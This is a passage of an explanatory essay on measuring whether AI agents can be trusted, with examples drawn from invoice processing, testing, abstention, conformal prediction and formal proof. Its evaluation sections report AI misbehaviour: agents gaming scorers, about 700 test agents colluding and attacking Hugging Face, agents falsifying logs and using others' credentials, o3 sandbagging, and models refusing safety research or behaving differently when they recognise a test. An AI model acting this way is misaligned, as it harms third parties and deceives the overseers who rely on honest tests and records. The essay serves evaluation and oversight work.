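| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the attempts makes the estimate so uncertain because it removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

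Someone who wants to rely on the model should usually count cheating as failure. If the invoice agent marks an invoice as matched without finding the delivery note, the company hasn't got what it asked for, whatever the scoring program reports. But 11.3 hours may understate what the model can do, because a run that ended in cheating doesn't show whether an honest attempt would have succeeded.

Models almost certainly exploit the way they are scored. How often they would do so in ordinary work is much less certain, because METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects the rate. Some cases are also ambiguous. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on finding obscure facts online, the model worked out which benchmark the question came from and obtained the answers. The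 result was useless as a measure of research skill, but a model told to find an answer online might use an answer key without intending to deceive its testers.

### Why agents under test attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one particular weakness, which the test's creators estimate is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to trick the scoring. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

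Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts to find out why. They had an AI model label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

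The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI did not use. They expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models' behaviour depended on what they took the test to measure.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, so a misunderstanding of the rules doesn't explain it. But the impossible tasks gave them a reason to keep searching for tricks, and some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. None of this would reassure the invoice company, because a manager could also give its agent an impossible task, such as matching every invoice to a purchase order when some invoices have none.

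The 97% figure covers only agents that had already joined the attack, so it doesn't measure how often agents behave this way. Wijk and colleagues also lacked time to check the labels closely, and the labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents, including some in which agents escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one test, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

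### Underperforming on purpose

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs worse than it could. In their study, Apollo and OpenAI tested for this by having o3 answer questions after it learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing the ability the questions measured. OpenAI reports that o3 underperformed in 1.7% of runs at a late stage of its capability training and in 10.8% by the time of its release. When the test was reversed so that a *low* score would block the model's release, o3's reasoning about being tested did not increase during training as it had in the original version. This suggests that o3 was responding to the stated consequences and not just to the word "evaluation".

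The result is good evidence that a model can underperform when a scenario gives it a reason to. But it comes from one contrived scenario, and OpenAI could not tell from the model's reasoning why it underperformed. o3 may have taken the warning about high scores as a hint about what its instructors wanted.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in more realistic work and found none. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they placed four models in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research by doing deliberately poor work. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that the researchers reviewed was a false alarm. Two models often openly refused to do safety research, which lowers a score without deception. The researchers caution that their tests could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is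 very confident it will not be caught.

Sandbagging is a smaller worry for the invoice company than for many other testers. An agent that did badly on purpose would cost the company some savings, because the director would keep checks she didn't need. Sandbagging matters more in tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, where people take a low score as evidence that the model is safe to release.

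### Making tests more realistic

Better tests can make it harder for an agent to tell a test from real work. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had another model simulate the user and the results of each action. On ordinary programming tasks, the most accurate model they tried could tell a simulated session from a real one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

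The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, because the task itself was a clue. Few people ask a deployed agent to retrain its replacement, so a model has good reason to suspect that any such request is a test. If a real request would look equally suspicious, *r* equals *s* and the test is still fair, but nobody can confirm this for work that agents don't yet do.

Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that one generation of models may find a test environment convincing, while the next may see that it is artificial. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said that Claude Opus 4.6 was so aware of being tested that Apollo could not properly evaluate the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend.

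### Replaying real work

Testers can reuse real tasks instead of inventing them. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

They then used replays to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. Of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than that assumption for eight.

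Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

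The invoice company could do something similar by giving a new agent last month's invoices with payments switched off. This would work well until the agent did something the clerk hadn't. If it emailed a supplier about a missing delivery note, there would be no recorded reply to give it. Williams and colleagues had the same problem with programming agents, and used another model to invent the missing responses. Once that model could consult the original session, the program code and records of similar actions, a third model could no longer tell sessions with invented responses from real ones. But the third model was checking for signs of fakery, so an invented supplier reply could pass that check and still be wrong.

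Replay also requires access to real records. The company has its own invoices, but OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. The most informative evidence about a model may therefore be available only to its developer.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look in a model's internal calculations for signs that it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used *linear probes*, which use a pattern in a model's internal numbers to separate test prompts from real ones. In each of six models, the best probe beat chance, with a discrimination score above 0.7. The models' answers showed no sign of test awareness at least 93.9% of the time, so the probes appear to detect something that the answers don't show.

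It's not certain that the pattern the probe detects is recognition of a test. The real prompts came from chat logs and the test prompts from a benchmark, so the probe might respond partly to differences in style. Its score for a prompt was also only weakly related to whether the model mentioned a test in its answer. However, when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the pattern in four of the models, those models mentioned being tested more often, which suggests that the two are connected.

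Testers can estimate q₂ − q₁, the difference that recognition makes to behaviour, by weakening such a pattern. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, according to its published report, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean that the model would be somewhat less safe in use than in tests. But Anthropic points out that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, it would make the same check in real use and behave just as well.

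Measuring whether a model recognizes a test is less useful without measuring how that recognition affects its behavior. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says that recognition shaped a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. A reader can't tell from the 43% whether to expect more or fewer failures in use. A company that rents a model usually can't inspect its internals, so it depends on the developer to publish such estimates.

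### Auditing a sample of real work

A more direct option is for the invoice company to check some of the agent's real payments. If it picks them at random after the agent has acted, the agent can't take extra care over the ones someone will check. The calculations for error-free tests then apply to the failure rate in use, so about 1,200 audited payments would again be enough if the clerk finds nothing wrong with them.

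The disadvantage is that mistakes do real damage before anyone finds them. If the clerk audits 5% of payments, he has a 4% chance of catching each wrong one. On average, 24 wrong payments would go through before he caught the first, at a cost of $48,000. Checking every payment at the start avoids most of that loss, but OpenAI warns that a model may behave well only where it believes someone is monitoring it. The agent's instructions and tools should therefore be the same whether or not a clerk will see the payment, so that its record with checks is evidence about its work without them.

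Auditors also need records that the agent can't change. In about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, the agents had falsified the record of some actions, apparently as small trials. The clerk should compare payments with bank statements and the suppliers' accounts, not with the agent's log.

Random audits are worst at catching rare failures. A payment error that occurs once in 100,000 invoices has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,200. OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents to search for misconduct, and Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. Such searches can find failures that a random sample would miss, but they don't measure how often those failures happen.

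## Systems that know when they are likely to be wrong

In a random audit, the clerk spends most of his time on payments that turn out to be correct. If the agent could point out the doubtful payments, he could check those and let the others through. Even an agent that gets one invoice in ten wrong could then handle part of the job unchecked.

### Confidence that sorts cases

An agent can be well calibrated without helping a clerk decide which invoices to check. For example, it might assign 90% confidence to every invoice and get 90% of them right. Suppose another agent assigns 60% confidence to every invoice it gets right and 55% to every invoice it gets wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but its discrimination, or ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, is perfect, so a clerk who checked only the 55% cases would see every mistake.

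The company can correct the second agent's calibration using its record, which shows that payments labeled "60%" have always been correct. It can't correct the first agent this way, because that agent gives every invoice the same label, so the company can't use the labels to tell which payments are more likely to be wrong. Discrimination is therefore more valuable than calibration, and it is the one that failed to improve on GAIA in the Princeton tests.

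### Setting a threshold

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence meets a threshold and hands over every other case, which is called *abstention*. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices, gets 100 wrong, and assigns each invoice one of five well-calibrated confidence levels. Each row below shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's level, so that the agent answers every invoice in that row and the rows above it.

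| Stated confidence | Invoices | Wrong | Share answered | Error rate among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 500 | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 200 | 4 | 70% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 150 | 15 | 85% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 95% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 50 | 40 | 100% | 10% |

On a graph of error rate against the share of invoices answered, this agent's curve rises from 0.2% to 10%. The curve for the agent that always states 90% would be flat at 10%, because that agent can only choose at random which invoices to answer. The curve for an agent with perfect discrimination would stay at zero until it had answered 900 invoices.

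The company's costs determine the thresholds. Unchecked payment is best when the agent's accuracy is above about 99.7%, checked payment between 96.4% and 99.7%, and handling by hand below that. If the company applies these thresholds to each group of invoices instead of to the agent's average accuracy, it can pay 500 invoices unchecked, gaining $15.96 on each. The clerk checks another 200, which gain $6.60 each, and handles 300 by hand, for a total gain of $9,300. Without the confidence scores, the company would lose $27 per invoice with the same agent, even if the clerk checked every payment.

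All this depends on the top group's true failure rate being as low as it was in the test. One mistake in 500 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.95%, three times the company's limit for unchecked payments. To show that the group meets the limit, the director would need 958 invoices from it handled without a mistake, which means testing about 1,900 invoices in all. She should also choose the threshold on one set of invoices and test it on another, because the threshold that performs best on any one set does so partly by luck.

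### Why language models guess

Many language models answer when they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This would happen even if the text contained no errors.

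Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests developers compete on discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing made-up facts.

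Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model with probability *c* of being right then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when c > t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. This is the company's own rule for unchecked reliance, with a benefit of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t). A wrong payment costs it 100 times what a correct one saves, so the matching deduction is 100 points and the threshold is about 99%.

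Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be cautious enough for it. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. They also want the change made in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a programming test, because a few separate tests for made-up facts have little influence while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

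The argument about scores is plainly right. It is less certain how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks, since developers can train a model on different rewards from those that a public test gives. But there is evidence that rewards of this kind do harm when developers train on them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that rewarding only correctness often makes calibration worse. Its alternative has the model state a confidence *q* along with each answer and subtracts a Brier score from the reward:

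result − (q − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence costs 0.81 points, and one stated with 10% confidence costs 0.01. The model's best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. Training with this reward improved accuracy and calibration together.

Better scoring can make a model abstain more often, but this helps the invoice company only if the model is also more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. At a 99% threshold, the agent that is 90% confident about everything would correctly abstain on every invoice.

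### How well current models abstain

Recent tests suggest that models still answer questions they should decline. *EARS* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models often do this on AbstentionBench, a large collection of such questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) adds that, on the same benchmark, training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that could control robots, using 6,069 pairs of pictures and instructions. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant more than one object. Larger models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family did little better than smaller ones. Letting the models reason for longer made them abstain less, possibly because it helped them invent a workable plan when they should have stopped. Newer models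 may do better, but the finding about reasoning agrees with AbstentionBench.

An invoice that could match either of two purchase orders resembles the ambiguous instructions. The company shouldn't rely on its agent to notice the ambiguity. Instead, a simple program could count the possible matches and send the invoice to the clerk if there is more than one.

Models don't reliably follow an instruction to abstain, either. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 100%, which no confidence can exceed, a model should never answer. But at that threshold, Gemma 3 27B still answered at least a fifth of the questions under seven of the 20 wordings the researchers tried.

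An abstention rate is hard to interpret without the rate at which the model declines questions it could have answered, because a model that declined everything would score 100% on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. The invoice company should measure both. *PhantomBench* found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts is a good guide to its behaviour on rare real ones. This suggests that the company could easily measure the abstention rate by including some test invoices that cite purchase orders that don't exist.

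### Conformal prediction

A company can also get a guarantee without trusting the agent's stated confidence. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases to decide how many candidate answers to keep for each new case. For example, if an agent matches invoices to purchase orders, it can rank the possible orders from most to least likely, and conformal prediction decides how many of them to keep for each invoice.

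1. The company collects a *calibration set* of 99 past invoices whose correct orders it knows.
2. It gives each invoice a *score*, which is the correct order's place in the agent's ranking. Say the correct order comes first for 80 invoices, second for 12, third for 5 and lower for 2.
3. It chooses a target, such as including the correct order 90% of the time, and finds the matching *quantile* of the scores. With n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, this is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here that is the 90th score, which is 2.
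4. For each new invoice, it keeps the agent's top two orders.

The kept orders will then include the correct one at least 90% of the time. If the new invoice comes from the same mix as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when the company sorts them all by score, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This argument holds regardless of how the agent works or how good it is, but a worse agent produces a longer list. Higher targets need more calibration invoices, with at least 333 needed for 99.7%.

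The company can pay against only one order, so a list of two is of little use. Another version of the method varies the length of the list, adding orders until their combined confidence reaches a limit set from the calibration cases. The company could then pay when the list contains a single order and pass every other invoice to the clerk.

However, the guarantee is an average over all cases like those in the calibration set, so it does not apply separately to the payments that this rule lets through. For 1,000 invoices, a 90% guarantee allows 100 lists to omit the correct order. If 500 lists contain a single order, all 100 failures could be among them, and a fifth of the unchecked payments would be wrong.

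The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each invoice or kind of invoice. If 5% of invoices are foreign, the lists could include the correct order for 95% of domestic invoices and no foreign ones and still meet the target. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. With 99 cases and no tied scores, the true share of lists that include the correct order typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points for any one set. The guarantee no longer applies if the invoices change after calibration, for example because a supplier alters its price list or a fraudster invents a new trick.

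### Certifying an agent by asking it repeatedly

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies this method to systems whose internal workings the user can't see. A tester asks the system each question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by size. For 50 to 100 questions, a person then checks whether the most frequent answer is right. The system's "reliability level" is the number of questions it got right divided by n + 1, where n is the number checked.

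Mouzouni tested several models, mostly on 80 to 500 calibration questions per benchmark. For GPT-4.1, he also used conformal prediction to make lists designed to include a correct answer 90% of the time.

| Benchmark | Reliability level | Lists with a correct answer | Questions never answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 96.8% | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.6% | 95.6% | 2.4% |
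| MMLU (academic subjects) | 83.4% | 83.8% | 15.2% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 75.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.9% | 70.7% | 26.8% |

The lists missed the target on three of the five benchmarks. Mouzouni attributes this to questions that GPT-4.1 never got right in 20 attempts, and on the remaining questions at least 96% of the lists included a correct answer. But the theorem is supposed to hold for any system, however bad, because it lets the list grow without limit, and a real list can contain only answers that the system has given. The guarantee therefore fails in practice when a system can't solve enough of the questions, which is when a user most needs a warning. The MMLU result is also uncertain. Later tables in the paper put it at about 98%, perhaps because they leave out the questions that the model never solved.

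The paper's claim that the method "requires no assumptions about the data distribution" is true only in the technical sense that the errors can follow any pattern. The calibration questions and later questions must still be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when someone draws them all at random from the same source. Mouzouni acknowledges that hand-picked test questions, an updated model or a hostile user can break this condition. This is a large assumption for a company paying invoices, because the model's supplier will update it and fraudsters choose their invoices to get past it. If the company knows how the mix of invoices has changed, it can reweight the calibration cases, but it can't do that for a type of fraud nobody has seen.

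The reliability level, which Mouzouni calls a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer is right, is a lower bound only on average over many calibration sets. If that answer is right 90% of the time and a person checks 50 questions, the reliability level has about a 43% chance of exceeding 90%. A perfect result on 50 questions gives a level of 98%, but at 95% confidence it rules out only failure rates above 5.8%.

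The company would also have to run the agent ten times on every real invoice, because the level describes the most frequent answer, not the first. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's error rate was 6.4% with one attempt and 4.6% with ten. On MMLU it fell only from 21.2% to 20.4%, because most of the mistakes there were consistent, like those of the agent that always failed on credit notes.

Despite the paper's title, its experiments used single questions, and Mouzouni leaves agents that take many steps to future work. The method is most useful as a low-effort way to reject a system. If the company checked 100 invoices and got a level of 70%, it could reject the system without further testing.

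### Scientist AI

The confidence scores discussed so far come from systems that learned to write what people would write or approve of. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that better calibration would not make such systems honest. A model could estimate perfectly how likely a person is to write a sentence without estimating whether the sentence is true. A company that receives an email saying a supplier has changed banks, for example, needs to know whether the supplier has really done so.

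They propose a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, with two parts. A *world model* generates theories that would explain the available data and gives each one a probability. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer given the theory) × P(theory given the data).

Suppose the system gives a 97% probability that the email reports a genuine change of bank and a 3% probability that it is fraudulent, in which case the payment would certainly be lost. If the system acted only on the most likely explanation, it would pay. Averaging over both explanations gives a 3% chance of losing the money, nearly ten times the risk the company allows for unchecked payments, so the system should send the invoice to the clerk.

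Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI to have no goals and only estimate probabilities. It could still make agents safer as a *guardrail*. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high. In the short term, they plan to adapt an existing language model for this role. Later, they plan to train a system from scratch, because an adapted model may keep behaviors it learned from imitating people.

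Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In mid-2026 his team published a mathematical case for its safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the two main ideas behind it. In training, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", and it is never rewarded for the effects its answers have on the world. This second property, called *consequence invariance*, is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people. Under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system by accident is extremely small, because serious harm would take coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes the system toward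 that.

The result holds only if its conditions are met. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the system as being built by researchers. One objection is that the strongest claims apply to an ideal system. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective has a single best solution, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer because of the effects it would have. They accept that a real neural network would only approximate that solution and that goal-seeking might still emerge. They expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the solution, but think it makes today's agents riskier.

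A predictor can also become part of an agent. If a program repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action, the combined system pursues the goal even though the predictor doesn't. LawZero would leave actions to separate code that people can audit, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. This helps only if the operator keeps those parts in place.

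The hardest objection to answer is that people can test calibration only where they eventually learn the truth. The clerk can phone the supplier and ask about its bank, so the company could compare hundreds of fraud estimates with what happened. Nobody can make that comparison for the chance that a new kind of agent will cause a disaster. The estimate also depends on which theories the world model generates, and if none of them involves a dishonest employee at the supplier, the average leaves that possibility out. Even for ordinary fraud, a guardrail would have to catch 299 fraudulent invoices without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, and many companies will never receive that many.

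## Reasoning that can be checked step by step

People can check some conclusions before acting on them, though they can't test an estimate of how likely a disaster is by waiting for one. Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking a completed grid takes a minute, and the check works equally well whether the solver was an expert or guessed. If an AI system gives its conclusions in a form that can be checked this way, the user has to rely only on the checker, which can be far simpler than the system.

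A cheap and accurate checker lowers the accuracy the system needs. When the clerk checks payments, the invoice company needs an agent that gets at least 96.4% of them right. If a program could catch every wrong payment for one cent, the minimum under the formula for checked use would be 0.01/20, or 0.05%, leaving aside the cost of running the agent. No such program exists for invoices, because the documents alone don't show whether the goods arrived or whether an email is genuine, but mathematics has something close to one.

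### What Lean checks

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing mathematics in a language so precise that a computer can check each step. Lean is one of the most widely used. Its users usually give short commands, such as one to simplify an expression, and Lean expands these into a complete proof in which each step follows one of a small set of logical rules. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step against those rules.

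A fault in anything that runs before the kernel can't let an invalid proof through. If an AI invents a step, or Lean expands a command incorrectly, the resulting proof breaks a rule and the kernel rejects it. A mathematician who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to judge whether the AI that wrote the proof is reliable. If she doubts the kernel, she can check the proof with another kernel written by different people.

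Some gaps remain, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains. A proof may rest on extra *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and an author could add a false one to complete the proof. It may contain the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept an unproved step for now. Some commands also hand part of the work to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. These gaps are easy to find, because Lean can list the axioms and shortcuts that a proof depends on. However, Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

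Suppose the invoice company wants a proof that its software always pays exactly what the company owes. A programmer writes this requirement as "the amount paid minus the amount owed equals zero", with both amounts in whole cents. If the programmer declares the amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 500 equals 0. Software that never paid anybody would satisfy the statement, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that it does. The mistake is in the *specification*, the precise statement of what counts as correct, and only someone who knows both Lean and what the company wants is likely to notice it.

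Specifications are easier to check in pure mathematics. A famous conjecture usually has a short statement that experts already agree on, even if its proof runs to hundreds of pages. Experts also have to check the definitions it uses, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

### When the proof and the paper differ

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. The model took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI also published a paper with a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*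 (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof is not a translation of that paper.

In an opening toy example, a user gives GPT-6 Astra a supposed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being nonnegative, but x − 1 is negative at x = 0. When the user asks for this argument in Lean, the model finds the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returns a valid proof. Anyone who sees only that Lean accepted the proof might wrongly conclude that the user's argument was sound.

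The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work are more technical. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses a different calculation and proves a weaker bound, which needs *m* + 5 derivatives. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong.

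How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to use. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. A reader can therefore rely on the Lean proof to learn whether the equations can break down, but not to use the paper's lemma in her own work. Bastounis and colleagues recommend that such papers go through ordinary peer review.

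They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. But their result concerns all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones. A careful mathematician can still compare one paper with its Lean code, as they did.

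### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. A system with that success rate would be useless if an expert had to check every answer, but it is acceptable if a machine can pick out the successes.

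Many of these results have not been checked by a machine. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI itself warned that some of the others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, but, as thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) points out, all three manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

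OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the release, but this can't be treated as an error rate because nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection in a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification. The overall figure of 42% is therefore a poor guide to any one field.

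According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but that he also expected some errors, possibly serious ones, and was worried about the proofs that Lean had not checked. Until someone checks those proofs, a reader should treat them as claims by a capable but fallible author. For the proofs that Lean has checked, the reader can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had done better in August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results and formalised them all.

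A Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important, and outsiders can check a proof only if they can see it. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so other mathematicians couldn't check it.

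### Reasoning from stated knowledge

Few questions outside mathematics have proofs, but a system can still use explicit rules to derive its answers from written facts. Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that trustworthy AI needs this ability. Doug Lenat founded Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist known for criticizing language models.

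They object that developers train language models to produce plausible text, which need not be correct. For example, when a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, it cited a nonexistent article, naming a real journal and people who had published there. Some of their other examples are out of date, such as ChatGPT's errors in 2023 about whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. But newer models still don't supply the facts behind an answer in a form that a simple program can check.

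Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have. Four of them bear directly on whether someone can rely on its conclusions:

- **Explanation.** A user can keep asking "Why is that?" until she reaches basic facts, each with a known source.
- **Deduction.** From "countries have borders" and "Andorra is a country", the system infers that Andorra has borders. It also notices when two statements contradict each other.
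- **Defeasibility.** Most everyday knowledge is true only by default, so the system revises its conclusions when new information arrives. If the stakes are high, it tells people that it is retracting an earlier answer.
- **Meta-knowledge.** The system has an accurate picture of what it doesn't know, and doesn't present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported claim.

Inference is slower in more expressive logics. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but only the king is the same person for every Swede. A logic that can express everything English can makes inference much too slow, while simpler, faster logics leave out much of the meaning. Cyc handles this with more than 1,100 reasoning programs, each specialised for particular kinds of problem.

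Cyc's owner keeps it closed to outsiders, and Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider it too complicated. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, they propose s(CASP), a freely available reasoner that has only a few mechanisms and works backwards from a question. Suppose the rules are that a bird flies unless it is abnormal and that penguins are abnormal. To determine whether Tweety flies, s(CASP) finds the rule about flying, then checks that Tweety is a bird and that nothing shows it to be abnormal. These steps are the explanation. If the answer is no, s(CASP) returns the steps that lead to the opposite conclusion.

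s(CASP) also separates two meanings of "not", which matters a good deal to the invoice company. A rule might let the agent pay any invoice that matches an order and is not disputed. If "not disputed" means that the company has no record of a dispute, the agent will pay even when the supplier's complaint is sitting unread in somebody's inbox. If it means that someone has established that there is no dispute, the agent will pay only after, say, a buyer has confirmed the price. The finance director can read the rule and choose which meaning she wants. She can put the same instruction to a language model, but she can't see from the instruction whether the model will follow it.

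### Gaps, slow growth and false premises

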